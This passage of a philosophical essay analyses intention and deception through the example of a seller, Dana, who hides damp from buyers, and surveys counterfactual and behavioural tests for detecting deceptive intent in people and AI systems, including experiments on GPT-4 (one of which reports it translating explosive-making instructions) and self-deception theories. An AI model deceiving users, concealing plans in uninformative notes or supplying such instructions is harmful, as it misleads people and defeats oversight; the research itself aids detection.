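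Bratman replies that someone can be determined to carry out a difficult rescue without believing that it will succeed. In Mele's example, the basketball player Joe Dumars is at the free-throw line with three seconds left and his team four points behind. He thinks their plan will probably fail, but his intention to play his part still helps him coordinate with his teammates. Alonso thinks Mele dismisses Velleman's challenge too quickly, and proposes that planning requires people to rely on succeeding, but not necessarily to believe that they will. A climber may similarly rely on an old rope without being convinced that it will hold. Clark takes a middle position in *Intentions, Intending, and Belief*, holding that anyone who intends to do something also believes that she will do it, but that the belief is not part of the intention.

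Dana's case does not depend on which side is right, because a belief need not be conscious either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about the self-knowledge that Anscombe's followers require. Dana might believe that the bookcase will keep buyers from finding out, and so arrange long viewings in that room, without ever having the thought. She would then believe something she sincerely denies, as Marcus says Gil does.

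Velleman's own theory requires more than a belief. He describes intentions as expectations that bring about their own fulfilment, are motivated by a desire for that fulfilment, and represent themselves as such. It is harder to see how Dana could have a state that represents itself in this way and still deny her aim. The theory also has a separate problem, which Bratman calls promiscuity. Velleman explains how an expectation moves people to act by saying that they have a general desire to know what they are doing, and so tend to do what they expect to do. By the same reasoning, someone who expects to trip over a step should feel some motivation to trip.

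### Whether planning needs access to one's plans

Other philosophers argue that people could not manage their plans without being aware of them. David Armstrong argues that a mind working towards a purpose must be aware of its current state to know what to think next. Sydney Shoemaker argues that beliefs and desires can make an action rational, but that revising them rationally requires further beliefs about them. Ally (2025) also argues, in *Action, Reason and Will*, that practical reasoning depends on consciousness, particularly on people's tendency to question their own experiences.

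Rosenthal replies that adjusting a plan is often just a competition between the states involved. On Wednesday, Dana's aim of covering the wall conflicted with her preference for uncluttered rooms. The aim may have prevailed because it was more strongly connected to her other aims, without her thinking further about either the aim or the preference.

This reply shows how a plan could change without the agent thinking about it. But the plan can't be cut off from her reasoning, because it has to help her find means and rule out options. A state that did all of this freely would come close to what Block calls access consciousness, even if she never had a thought about it. Dana's plan would be available when she arranges furniture and viewings but not when she answers questions. Bratman's theory leaves open how widely available a plan must be, so whether hers is available enough to count as an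 intention may have no sharp answer.

An experiment by the psychologist Larry Jacoby suggests that concealment in particular may need awareness. Participants saw a word such as "reason", then the stem "rea–", which they had to complete with a different word. People who had consciously seen the word mostly managed this. When the word appeared too briefly for them to notice, they tended to use it anyway. Rosenthal answers that they were following the instruction as they understood it, because they had to avoid a word they had seen and thought they had seen none. The result therefore concerns unconscious perception and doesn't settle whether intentions can be unconscious. It does suggest that people have difficulty withholding information they don't know they have. That would be a reason to doubt that Dana concealed the survey if she had never consciously taken it in, but she had read it.

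The access that planning requires need not be verbal. The poker player who lost the ability to speak and write could still plan a bluff over several hands. A written note can also carry a plan from one day to the next without stating its purpose. If Dana writes "bookcase, 3 p.m." in her diary, that is enough to get her to move the bookcase in front of the wall, though the note doesn't mention the damp. A language model working on a long task could leave itself equally uninformative notes, and there is some evidence that models also plan ahead in their activations. One of the benefits that Bratman attributes to planning is coordination with other people, which an unacknowledged plan loses. Dana can ask an assistant to put the bookcase against that wall, but she can't ask for help in hiding the damp.

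### A checklist of plan roles

An investigator can ask the following questions when examining evidence about a person or an AI system. None of them is about whether the agent is aware of the plan or would admit to it.

1. Does some state represent another party's false belief as a goal, or as a step towards one? Without such a state, there may be an intention but not an intention to deceive.
2. Does that state guide what the agent does, so that it keeps track of what the other party believes and adjusts? Even a lie on the spur of the moment needs some guidance of this kind.
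3. If one way of causing or maintaining the false belief fails, does the agent look for another? A fixed habit would not lead it to do so.
4. Does the agent reject options that it would otherwise choose because they would reveal the truth?
5. Does the agent treat the matter as settled, without weighing up afresh each time whether to deceive? A plan for the future requires this, but a spontaneous lie does not.
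6. Does the aim survive minor changes in circumstances but remain open to reconsideration when something important changes?

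## The view that intention shows in how choices would change

Most questions on that checklist concern what an agent would do if its circumstances changed. Some computer scientists define intention by one such question, which is whether the agent would still have had a reason to act as it did if the outcome had been guaranteed anyway. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, give the example of Alice, who waters her plants. She would no longer want to water them if they were certain to grow without her, so she intends to make them grow by watering them.

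An investigator applying this counterfactual test of intent has to know or work out what the agent wants and expects, but doesn't need to know whether the agent is aware of wanting it.

### Dana's reasons in numbers

Suppose hiding the damp takes Dana 1 unit of effort, a sale is worth 10 units to her, and buyers will buy only if they think the house is dry. If she hides the damp, she gets 10 − 1 = 9. If she leaves the wall bare, the buyers see the stain and don't buy, and she gets 0. So she hides it.

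Now suppose the buyers were going to believe the house was dry whatever she did. Leaving the wall bare would then bring her 10, compared with 9 for moving the wardrobe, so she would have no reason to move it. She therefore intended their false belief. The wardrobe also darkens the room, but this is a side effect. If the room were going to be dark anyway, she would still need to hide the damp, because leaving the wall bare would still bring her 0.

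| Held fixed as if Dana had hidden the damp | What leaving the wall bare would bring her | At least as good as hiding it (9)? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | No |
| The room is darker | 0 | No |
| The buyers think the house is dry | 10 | Yes |
| The buyers buy the house | 10 | Yes |
| The room is darker and the buyers think the house is dry | 10 | Yes, but the darkness adds nothing |

Dana intends both the sale and the belief that leads to it. Ward and colleagues make the same point with a robot that fetches coffee. If delivering the coffee requires the robot to get beans, work the espresso machine and resist being switched off, it intends each of those steps.

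Formally, let *π* be what the agent does, *π′* an alternative, and *Y* a set of outcomes. The agent intends the outcomes in *Y* if

EU(*π*) ≤ EU(*π′*, with *Y* fixed as it would be under *π*)

and no smaller set satisfies the inequality. EU stands for expected utility, the value of each possible result weighted by how probable the agent thinks it is. For the buyers' belief the inequality reads 9 ≤ 10, which is true, and for the darkness it reads 9 ≤ 0, which is false. The requirement that no smaller set will do is called minimality. It excludes the last row of the table, where the darkness would otherwise count as intended merely because it appears alongside the belief.

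An agent can intend an unlikely outcome. If the wardrobe fooled only one buyer in five, hiding the damp would bring Dana 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1 on average, still better than 0. With the buyers' beliefs fixed as before, leaving the wall bare would bring her 2. So she still intends to fool them, just as Davidson's carbon copier intends to make ten copies without knowing that he is making them.

The numbers have to reflect what actually motivates Dana. If an investigator based them on what she would say she values, such as a well-arranged room, the calculation would leave out the buyers' belief.

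### Several reasons and several alternatives

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) worked out much of this formal method in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*. They represent a situation as a set of variables linked by equations. In Dana's case, one equation would make the buyers' belief depend on whether they can see the stain, and another would make the sale depend on their belief. The model also includes the agent's probabilities and values.

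Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use minimal sets of outcomes because agents often have more than one reason to act. Suppose Louis plants a bomb at a table where his cousin Rufus is going to have lunch with Sibella. He wants them both dead and values each death equally. If either were certain to die anyway, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill the other, so a test that considered one death at a time would imply that he intended neither. They instead look for the smallest set of outcomes that would remove his reason to plant the bomb if all of them were guaranteed. Here, that set contains both deaths. If Louis gains only from Rufus's death, the set contains only that death, and Sibella's is a side effect.

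The result also depends on which alternatives the investigator considers. In their example, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. If the alternative is not working, he intends both to earn the money and to impress her. But if everyone expected him to take another job that paid the same and would have pleased his parents, he intends only to impress his girlfriend.

The same thing can happen with Dana. Suppose she could have had the damp repaired for 6 units, leaving her with 4. If repair is the only alternative considered, holding the buyers' belief fixed makes no difference to her choice, because they would also think the house dry after a repair, so she intends only to save the cost of the repair. If leaving the wall bare is also an alternative, she intends both to save that cost and to make the buyers believe the house is dry. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest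 comparing an action with doing nothing and, in some cases, with what society regards as the moral choice. They accept that people may disagree about which comparison is right.

### Requirements for a definition that fits algorithms

In *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, Ashton (2021) uses law to work out what it would mean for an algorithm to intend something. Someone suing for deceit, for example, must show that the defendant intended them to act on a false statement, and nobody can show this of an algorithm without a definition of intent that applies to algorithms. Ashton draws twelve requirements for such a definition, mainly from English and American law. Under these requirements, an agent can intend only results that it foresees, judged by its own view of the world rather than by the facts. It need not think those results likely or succeed in bringing them about. If it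 intends an end, it also intends the necessary means.

The first requirement on Ashton's list is that agents can intend only what they are aware of "or are potentially aware of". In the definition that follows, this means that the agent must be able to observe or infer the result. That is much weaker than Bayne's or Anscombe's view, though it sounds similar. Dana meets the condition because she can easily infer that her buyers will think the house is dry. She doesn't have to be aware that she is aiming at that belief. The shorter list of seven requirements that Ward and colleagues take from Ashton leaves awareness out.

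Ashton's definition also requires that the agent had an alternative, foresaw that its action could cause the result, and aimed at the result. An implicit aim is enough, meaning that the agent had another option it expected to be less likely to cause the result. Ashton defends this standard as the one courts use when they cannot observe a defendant's thoughts, for example when someone points a loaded gun at another person's head and fires.

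That clause is too broad for the question about deception. Dana could have left the wall bare, which would have been less likely to darken the room, so she would count as having aimed at the darkness, and the tactical bomber would count as having aimed at the civilian deaths. The counterfactual test separates these side effects from aims. The law sometimes treats a nearly certain side effect as intended too, and Ashton's *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021) adds a definition to cover such cases.

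### What the 2024 definition repairs

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define intention in two steps. They first identify the variables an agent intends to affect, then the values it intends those variables to take. They need the second step for cases such as a risky operation in which the patient dies. The surgeon intended to affect whether the patient lived, but did not intend the death. They therefore say that an agent intends the possible value it would like best.

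Ward and colleagues found two faults in that second step. It can imply that an agent intends something it cannot influence, and that the agent does not intend the outcome it acted for. Their example is an algorithm that recommends either videos that suit the user's taste or addictive ones, and gains whenever the user watches. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, which is the best possible result for the algorithm, but the algorithm cannot cause it. Under the 2018 definition, the algorithm intends the user to watch only in the cases where the user falls asleep.

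Ward and colleagues repair this by fixing an outcome only in particular circumstances, which they call settings, and requiring both the set of outcomes and the set of settings to be minimal. This excludes a setting in which the user falls asleep regardless, because fixing the outcome there changes nothing, and keeps the settings in which the recommendation makes the difference. Similarly, suppose one of Dana's buyers never enters the damp room and would think the house dry in any case. Dana does not intentionally cause his false belief, but she does intentionally cause the beliefs of buyers who would otherwise have seen the stain.

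They also prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own model of the world. Actual causation refines the idea that the outcome would not have happened without the action. If Suzy breaks a bottle with a rock while Billy stands ready to throw his own if she doesn't, her throw caused the bottle to break, even though it would have broken without her throw. The refined definition counts her throw as a cause by holding fixed the fact that Billy did not throw. An agent therefore cannot intentionally cause anything it believes is beyond its influence.

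The phrase "in the agent's own model" excludes a well-known case. Louis, now on his way to murder his uncle, is so nervous that he loses control of his car and kills a pedestrian, who happens to be his uncle. He wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he didn't know who the pedestrian was, so he did not kill his uncle intentionally.

Another result is that an agent can intend an outcome only if, in a diagram of causes, arrows lead from its decision to the outcome and from there to something it values. In Dana's case, arrows run from the wardrobe to the buyers' belief and then to the sale. An arrow also runs from the wardrobe to the darkness of the room, but none leads from the darkness to anything she cares about, so she cannot have intended it.

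### How the description of a case can change the result

An investigator has to choose the variables, and the choice can change the verdict. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show this with a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley will stop before it reaches five people only if it hits a man on a side track. If hitting the man and killing him are separate variables, the person who diverts the trolley intends to hit him but not to kill him. If they are a single variable, the person also intends to kill him. This is the problem of closeness again, in mathematical form. The problem is less serious in Dana's case, because the sale depends on what the buyers believe, whereas the trolley would stop even if the man survived.

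Mixed motives cause more problems for her case. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a student who values good grades and a job equally and will get the job only if she gets the grades. Either would be enough to make her study. Guaranteeing the grades also guarantees the job, so the grades alone form the minimal set, and she counts as not intending to get the job.

Dana could avoid being counted as intending to deceive in the same way. Suppose she likes the look of a covered wall, and values it at 3. Hiding the damp now brings her 3 + 10 − 1 = 12. Fixing only the buyers' belief would make leaving the wall alone worth 10, which is still less than 12. Fixing the fact that the wall is covered would make leaving it alone worth 13, since a covered wall both pleases her and fools the buyers. The covered wall is then the minimal set, and the false belief no longer counts as intended, even though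 the sale is worth more than three times as much to her as the decor. The 2024 definition uses the same kind of minimality, so it gives the same result.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner handle the student's case by adding a variable for the sense of accomplishment she gets from her grades, and the same remedy works here. If how the room looks to Dana and whether the wall is covered are separate variables, the minimal set contains the look of the room and the buyers' belief, so she intends both. An investigator therefore needs to separate an agent's innocent motive from the means that serves both that motive and the deceptive one. Otherwise, the test can miss the deceptive intention.

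### From intention to deception

The traditional definition of deception also has a condition about what the deceiver believes, and *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) applies a similar one to AI systems. In a 2023 paper, Ward and three co-authors combined such a condition with the counterfactual test. Under their definition, as reported in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026), one agent deceives another about a proposition if the first agent intentionally causes the second's decision or action, the second believes the proposition and it is false, and the first does not believe it.

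On this definition, an agent believes something if it acts as though it had observed that it is true, and would act differently if it observed that it was false. Dana hides the wall with furniture, as she might if she had just seen the damp, and would presumably leave it uncovered if a builder showed her that it was dry. She therefore believes the house is damp. She says it's dry, but she would say that whether it was damp or not, so her words carry little information about what she believes. On this definition, she deceives her buyers without needing the two contradictory beliefs that Marcus attributes to Gil. The definition doesn't allow an agent to believe a proposition and its negation at once.

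Oddly, the definition, as Starace and colleagues report it, does not require the deceiver to have caused the false belief. The intention concerns only the other person's decision. Suppose an agent sends a buyer flowers to win a sale. The buyer has already concluded, for reasons of his own, that the house is dry, and the agent knows that it is damp. All three conditions hold, although the flowers did not cause the buyer's false belief. Applying the counterfactual test directly to the false belief, as in Dana's calculation, avoids this problem.

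### Inferring intention from behaviour

The test so far requires knowing the agent's values and its model of the world. Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version that requires neither. The investigator guarantees the outcome and watches whether the agent changes what it does. If it does, the agent behaviourally intended that outcome, subject to the same minimality conditions as before.

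Dana's Friday viewing differs from this test because her buyers had read the survey, so she could not have made them think the house was dry. In the test, buyers believe it is dry whatever she does. A closer match would be a buyer who tells Dana that his own surveyor has declared the house dry and that nothing he sees will change his mind. If she leaves the bookcase in the hall for him too, an aim to influence what buyers believe explains her choice on both days. A dislike of ugly stains would have led her to cover the wall both times.

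Ward and colleagues prove that the behavioural and subjective versions agree under two conditions. The agent must choose the best option under every change an investigator might make, and it must depart from the alternative only when doing so is strictly better for it. The second condition deals with ties. If moving the bookcase had no downside for Dana, she might move it for the convinced buyer too, and an observer would then miss her intention. The first condition matters more in practice, because an agent that makes mistakes or misunderstands the change may alter its behaviour for reasons unrelated to its goal.

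### Tests on a game-playing agent and on GPT-4

Ward and colleagues first apply the behavioural test to published experiments with CoinRun, a video game where a character runs through a level to collect a coin. Researchers trained one agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they put a coin directly in front of it, the agent kept running to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for what it did. Another agent, trained with coins in varied places, went for the coin wherever it was and did not go on to the end when the coin was directly in front of it. Ward and colleagues conclude that the second agent intended to get the coin and the first did not, though both would look equally purposeful on an ordinary level. They admit that they could not check every combination of outcomes, which the full definition requires.

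Ward and colleagues then tested GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, by changing its prompts. When a user said he thought he was having a heart attack and asked whether to chew aspirin, GPT-4 told him to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it told him to chew an aspirin unless he was allergic. They take this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended the user to seek help.

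In another test, the researchers instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana", and it hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting when the user mentioned a banana unprompted but continued when the user mentioned an apple, so it intended "banana" and not just any fruit. When the researchers added that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", GPT-4 steered the conversation to monkeys and then to bananas.

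The last test gives a more awkward result. A user asked GPT-4 for an English translation of a French text that contained instructions for making C-4, an explosive, and GPT-4 provided it. When the researchers repeated the request but added that the user already knew how to make C-4, GPT-4 refused. Its behaviour changed once the user's knowledge was guaranteed, so a naive application of the test implies that it had intended to teach the user to make explosives.

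Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the text was until the remark named it, much as Louis did not recognise his uncle. In that case the test gives the wrong answer, because the remark changed the model's understanding as well as the outcome. Or GPT-4 may have understood the text from the start, and the remark made it give more weight to avoiding harm than to being helpful. They allow that, in this second case, GPT-4 may have intended to instruct the user after all.

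The second explanation seems too favorable to the test. A remark that changes the model's aims reveals its earlier aims no better than one that changes its understanding. Telling a model "the buyer already believes the house is dry" carries the same risk, because the sentence draws attention to damp. A simpler weakness is that each demonstration compares a few replies, yet Ward and colleagues treat any difference in meaning as a change of policy.

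### Later work on what behaviour can show

Formal work since then has mostly clarified the limits. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) finds that even if an AI system is competent and pursues its goals optimally, its observed behaviour narrows down but does not uniquely determine its beliefs or what it will do in new environments. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) lists the assumptions under which experiments could in principle identify an agent's goal. The investigator must be able to observe everything and redesign the environment, and the agent must maximise its utility and generalise perfectly to new situations. According to the paper, these assumptions are unlikely to hold for agents built on language models.

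An investigator can still learn something by changing only what the potential victim knows. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, separates a model's preference for a false statement from its sensitivity to the benefit of misleading the recipient. A model might prefer the false statement for some other reason, in which case the recipient's knowledge should make no difference. In experiments on two families of openly available models, using guessing games and simulated stock trading, some behaviour looked deceptive but did not come from a deceptive mechanism. Other interventions gave direct evidence that the recipient's knowledge could affect whether the model preferred to deceive. Thursday and Friday in Dana's week show the same contrast. Shkolnikov adds that even a deceptive mechanism does not establish that the model is the agent behind the deception, since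 the objective or strategy may have come from elsewhere.

### Whether everything that adapts has intentions

An informal version of the counterfactual idea is called "algorithmic intent". It treats intent as whatever makes behaviour keep producing results that rank high by some recognisable preference, whether or not the agent knows of the preference. For example, a father who has resolved to talk calmly with his teenage son still loses his temper and makes threats, mostly when calm talk is not getting him what he wants. These lapses serve a purpose, and assuming he has that purpose makes them easier to predict. By contrast, someone who forgets to carry the one in a sum makes a mistake that serves no purpose, and corrects it as soon as anyone points it out. The word "algorithmic" is used because the claim is about the pattern in behaviour, not about what the father feels himself to be doing.

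One objection is that this view counts far too many things as intended. Natural selection favoured light skin where sunlight is weak because it helps people make vitamin D. But nobody would say that a man has pale skin because he intends to get more vitamin D, especially if he has never heard of it. Ward and colleagues concede a similar point about their behavioural definition, under which any system that adapts when its circumstances change may count as having intentions. A thermostat turns the heating off when the sun warms the room, so by that definition it would seem to intend to keep the room warm.

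The usual reply comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the intentional stance, which means predicting what something will do by treating it as an agent with beliefs and goals. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* adopts a version of it, on which a system has a belief to the extent that crediting it with the belief helps to predict its behaviour. Goals can be treated in the same way. Crediting the pale man with a goal adds nothing to what can be predicted about his skin from biology, and a thermostat's behaviour can be predicted from the temperature at which its switch opens. But someone who credited Dana with wanting buyers to think the house dry could have predicted the borrowed bookcase, the interest in the garden and the bare wall on Friday, none of which would have been expected from her habits alone.

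The skin example also shows that the length of time matters. If a pale man got all his vitamin D from food, his own skin would stay the same, though his descendants' skin might change over many generations. He therefore fails the behavioural test even if his lineage passes it. The same question arises for AI systems that learn by trial and error. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) considers systems that learn which actions are rewarded without building a model of why. It cites the legal philosopher Antony Duff's definition, on which a person acts with the intention of bringing about a result if she wants it, believes that her action might bring it about, and acts because of that belief. This definition doesn't require planning, so such a system might qualify, though the paper concedes that this may stretch the notion of belief too far. If the reward were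 suddenly guaranteed, such a system might go on acting as before until further training changed its habits. An investigator would have to decide whether a change that only training can produce shows what the system intended or what the training favoured.

The intentional stance makes intention a matter of degree, and seems to make it depend on who is doing the predicting. A heating engineer doesn't need to think of a thermostat as having goals, but a child might find it helpful. Someone who completely understood Dana's brain as a physical system could likewise predict her furniture-moving without mentioning goals. Defenders can answer that the pattern in her conduct would still be there, and that a predictor who ignored it would have to work out each viewing separately. Other philosophers think usefulness is the wrong standard. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* mentions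 a rival view, on which an agent properly has a belief only if some structure inside it represents what it believes. If intentions work the same way, Dana's conduct is good evidence that she intends to deceive, but whether she does depends on what her brain represents.

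## Self-deception as intended, merely motivated, or functional

Dana read a survey that found damp in a house, yet she now sincerely says the house is dry. The natural explanation is that she has deceived herself. If deceiving means intentionally causing a false belief, she must have intended to cause one in herself, and that intention could hardly succeed if she noticed it. Self-deception is therefore one of the most familiar reasons to think that people have deceptive intentions they would deny. Many philosophers reply that self-deception involves no intention to deceive, and *A Functional Analysis of Self-Deception* (Krstić 2025) extends that reply to some cases where people deceive one another.

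### Two puzzles

In *Real self-deception*, Mele (1997) distinguishes a static puzzle from a dynamic one. The static puzzle is about what the self-deceiver believes. When one person deceives another, the deceiver normally knows the truth and the victim believes something false. A husband who deceives himself about his wife's affair is both deceiver and victim, so he seems to believe both that she is unfaithful and that she is not. The dynamic puzzle is how he could deceive himself. A plan to deceive someone usually fails if the victim knows about it, and the husband would know about his own plan.

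The dynamic puzzle depends on the Knowledge Thesis, the claim that people know what they are intentionally doing. Anscombe's followers therefore have to answer it. Marcus does so by saying that Gil knows his aim but cannot express it. Anyone who accepts unacknowledged intentions can say that the husband has a plan without knowing it.

Forgetting can also solve both puzzles. Mele imagines Ike, a forgetful prankster who writes in his diary that he was brilliant in class that day. Ike knows this is false but expects to forget, and weeks later he reads the entry and believes it. He has deceived himself intentionally without holding both beliefs at once. Robert Audi, in a commentary published with the article, replies that this is only "self-caused deception", since Ike may end up in the same state as anyone who trusts a false document. Mele agrees that the case is far from ordinary self-deception.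 The case also doesn't support the idea of unconscious intentions, because Ike was aware of his plan when he wrote the entry.

### Hidden intentions

Mele also gives a more everyday example. Sid is very fond of Roz, a classmate he often studies with, and wants her to love him. She refuses to go out with him and reminds him that she has a steady boyfriend. Sid decides that she is playing hard to get and takes her refusals as evidence that she loves him.

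Intentionalists hold that Sid interprets the refusals this way to make himself believe that Roz loves him. *Self-deception as self-signalling* (Mijović-Prelec and Prelec, 2010) describes this view as taking the analogy with deceiving other people seriously. Donald Davidson thought that self-deceivers must be aware that the evidence favours the unwelcome conclusion, since otherwise they would have no reason to treat the evidence unfairly. On his account, Sid believes that Roz does not love him, and this belief moves him to produce the opposite one. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics and Self-Deception*, Davidson dealt with the static puzzle by distinguishing believing two contradictory things from believing a contradiction. Sid can hold both beliefs as long as he never puts them together, because his mind is "not wholly integrated".

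David Pears divided the mind more sharply, and sometimes treated the hidden part as a kind of agent. Krstić objects that one part of Sid would then be deceiving another, so Sid would not be deceiving himself. A hidden part with plans of its own would also resemble the anarchic hand, whose goals Bayne does not attribute to the patient.

José Luis Bermúdez makes fewer assumptions about the mind. In his commentary on Mele's article, he argues that a self-deceiver need only intend to believe something whether or not it is true. Sid would not have to think that Roz doesn't love him, so he would not need contradictory beliefs. Bermúdez also denies that people always know what they are intentionally doing. Sid might be able to discover his intention by introspection, but it won't interfere with his self-deception unless he looks for it. Unlike the veteran poker player, Sid would presumably deny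 his intention if asked.

The main argument for these hidden intentions is that self-deception is selective. People do not believe everything they would like to be true, and Bermúdez and William Talbott argue that an intention explains why they deceive themselves about some things and not others. Mele illustrates the argument with Don, who convinces himself that a journal was wrong to reject his paper. Earlier, Don had wanted just as strongly to believe that the paper was ready to submit, and his evidence for that was no weaker, yet he kept revising it for another week. An intentionalist can say that Don decided to deceive himself about the rejection but not about the paper's readiness.

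Mele replies that something must explain why Don formed the intention on only one of these occasions, and that the same thing might explain his bias directly. Don may have been anxious not to submit a flawed paper, but after the rejection he may not have cared much about being wrong about the referees. If that difference is enough to make him careful in one case and careless in the other, we don't need to posit an intention as well. This removes the argument for a hidden intention, though it isn't evidence against one.

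### Biased thinking without a plan

Mele's own account requires only a desire and some ordinary habits of thought. Even people with nothing at stake tend to look for evidence that confirms a hypothesis, and to notice it more readily than evidence against. They also give too much weight to whatever comes easily to mind. For example, people may think that far more English words begin with "r" than have it as their third letter, because they can recall words more easily by their first letter. Sid's wish that Roz loved him can trigger these habits by leading him to test the hypothesis that she does and by making anything encouraging more vivid. He ends up with a false belief that his evidence does not support, but he never planned to acquire it and need never have believed the opposite.

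Mele's best experimental support is a 1987 study by the psychologist Ziva Kunda. She gave 75 women and 86 men an article claiming that caffeine put women at risk of a disease associated in its advanced stages with breast cancer. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little. Among the men, who were not at risk according to the article, heavy consumers were slightly more convinced than light ones. When the reported danger was modest, the difference between the two groups of women disappeared. The women who consumed a lot may have looked harder for flaws in the article, or they may have read it less carefully. Either would explain the result without assuming that they intended to believe caffeine is safe.

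To explain why people are biased on some subjects and not others, Mele draws on a theory that people need less evidence for a belief if they are more afraid of wrongly rejecting it than of wrongly accepting it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats his example of a CIA officer accused of treason. The officer's parents would find it terrible to wrongly believe him guilty, so a little evidence persuades them that he is innocent. The agents who work for him would be in danger if they wrongly trusted him, so they demand more evidence, even if they also hope he is innocent.

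In Pedrini's collection *Philosophy of Self-Deception* (2012), Mele applies the same idea to a jealous husband who believes on thin evidence that his wife is having an affair, although he hopes she isn't. The husband may be most afraid of wrongly trusting her and losing the chance to save the marriage. It is harder to see why he would set out to give himself such a painful belief. Bermúdez replies that people often have motives like these without deceiving themselves, so the consequences of mistakes cannot be the whole explanation.

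Mele's account looks weakest when people actively avoid a thought. Another commentator, Christian Perring, describes a twice-divorced man, Sam. A friend has seen Sam's wife with another man, and Sam tells himself that he is not going to think about it. He turns on the television, drinks a few beers and does not return to the subject for weeks. Perring calls this intentional self-deception, and points out that Sam hides nothing from himself when he decides to avoid the evidence.

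Mele distinguishes between directing one's attention intentionally and directing it in order to deceive oneself. In his example, Beth, a twelve-year-old whose father has died, looks at photographs of herself with him because they comfort her, and so comes to believe, falsely, that she was his favourite. The counterfactual test of intent can help decide whether Sam is like Beth, by considering what he would do if he were certain of still believing in Sally's fidelity after going over the evidence. If he would then be willing to go over it, he was avoiding it in order to keep his belief. If he would still turn on the television because the thoughts themselves are painful, keeping the belief was a side effect.

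Self-deceivers also sometimes behave as if they knew the truth. A woman who insists that her husband is faithful may start asking where he has been. Mele's *Self-deception* (1998), an entry in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains this by suspicion. On this account, she believes that he is faithful but also believes that there is a significant chance she is wrong, and the two beliefs are consistent. Kent Bach instead distinguishes believing something from thinking it, and says that a betrayed husband might act on the belief that his wife is unfaithful while keeping the thought from coming to mind.

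Even a suspicion of damp might make Dana cover the wall. But if she only suspects damp and on the whole believes the house is dry, she does not meet the belief condition in the traditional definition of deception, or even Carson's weaker version of it. If she is like Bach's husband, she believes the wall is damp and could meet both versions.

### Behaviour whose function is to mislead

Krstić thinks Mele's account leaves out the deception in self-deception. Mele once told his son that some keys were on his desk, wrongly believing they were, and he says that in one sense of the word he deceived his son. Krstić replies that Mele misled his son by mistake, and that neither mistakes nor accidents are deception. He distinguishes the two with an example from J. L. Austin. A man who shoots his neighbour's donkey thinking it is his own makes a mistake. If he aims at his own donkey but it moves and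 he hits his neighbour's, that is an accident. On Mele's account, Sid acquires a false belief while thinking it is true, which looks like a mistake.

Krstić's alternative comes from biology. When aggression fails to drive off a predator, the western hognose snake rolls onto its back, opens its mouth and plays dead. Krstić distinguishes the function of this behaviour from its result. He says the function of the heart is to beat, and the result is that blood circulates. Similarly, the function of playing dead is to mislead, and the result is that the predator goes away. On his account, behaviour is deceptive if its function is to mislead and it does mislead, whether or not the animal intends anything.

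Krstić argues that people can be in the same position as the snake. Some women in Renaissance Venice dilated their pupils with an extract of the plant belladonna because large pupils looked beautiful. Pupils widen when people look at someone they find sexually exciting, so in his view the women looked attractive because they gave a false impression of interest. They wanted to look attractive but did not know how the extract achieved this. He concludes that they engaged in deception without intending to mislead anyone.

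Under Krstić's definition, a person deceives himself about something if:

1. he acts in a certain way because of a desire, emotion or interest, or as part of a strategy that need not be conscious;
2. the function of acting that way in that context is to mislead; and
3. because it has that function, he ends up misled.

Sid clearly meets the first condition. Whether he meets the others depends on the function of his rationalising, and Krstić says it is fairly uncontroversial that rationalisations are designed to mislead. Krstić's case against Mele relies heavily on this claim. Without it, Sid's reasoning would be a mistake on Krstić's account too.

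Krstić distinguishes a behaviour's function from a lucky effect by defining the function as whatever natural selection, or some comparable process, recently favoured the behaviour for. If one snake happened to faint and a predator lost interest, that would be luck. Misleading predators becomes the function of fainting once snakes that faint survive more often because predators take them for dead.

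Such a history is harder to find for Sid. Suppose he habitually rationalises because it relieves his anxiety. Comforting beliefs relieve anxiety whether they are true or false, so the habit may persist because it comforts him, not because it misleads him. The snake's act cannot be explained this way, because a predator that saw through it would not go away.

Krstić accepts that a function can be hard to identify, and leaves much of that task to other work. A man who ignores signs that his wife doesn't love him may only be avoiding something unpleasant, as people avert their eyes from an ugly sight. Some self-deception also seems to do no good, as when parents blame themselves for a child's death from leukaemia. Krstić answers that harmful traits can persist because selection has not yet removed them. But he would still need to explain what had favoured this kind of self-blame, and why misleading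 the parents was part of it.

Dana's conduct fits the theory better than Sid's. The first time she put a wardrobe over a damp patch, she may have done it for the decor, and any quick sale that followed was luck. But suppose houses with covered walls kept selling quickly, and this gave her a habit of covering damp. The habit would have persisted because it misled buyers, so misleading them would be its function even if she never connected the covered walls with the quick sales. Training that rewarded a language model for sales could produce a similar habit. Someone who accepted Krstić's definition could call both Dana and the model deceptive, but would still have to find out whether either had an intention.

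### Experiments on hidden beliefs and hidden effort

Several psychologists have tried to find people who believe and disbelieve the same thing. In experiments by Ruben Gur and Harold Sackeim, people listened to recorded voices and said whether each was their own. Some failed to recognise their own voice but still showed the changes in skin response that usually accompany recognition. Gur and Sackeim concluded that these people had an unconscious belief that contradicted what they said.

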